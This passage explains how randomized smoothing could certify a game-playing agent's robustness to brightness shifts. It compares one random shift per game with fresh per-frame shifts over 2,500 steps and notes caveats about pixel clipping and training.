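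Smoothing could use the same advantage. Suppose an agent adds one random brightness shift, with a standard deviation of 0.4 (102 grey levels), at the start of each game and keeps it until the end. If 90 per cent of these games reach a certain score, the bound that Wang and colleagues use for pixel noise guarantees that at least 61 per cent still do when the lighting shifts every frame by the same amount, up to 102 grey levels. If the lighting could change at each of 2,500 steps and the agent drew a new random shift each time, the same guarantee would cover only about two grey levels per frame. Both calculations ignore the fact that pixel values are cut off at black and white, and the agent would first have to learn to play well at very different brightness levels.
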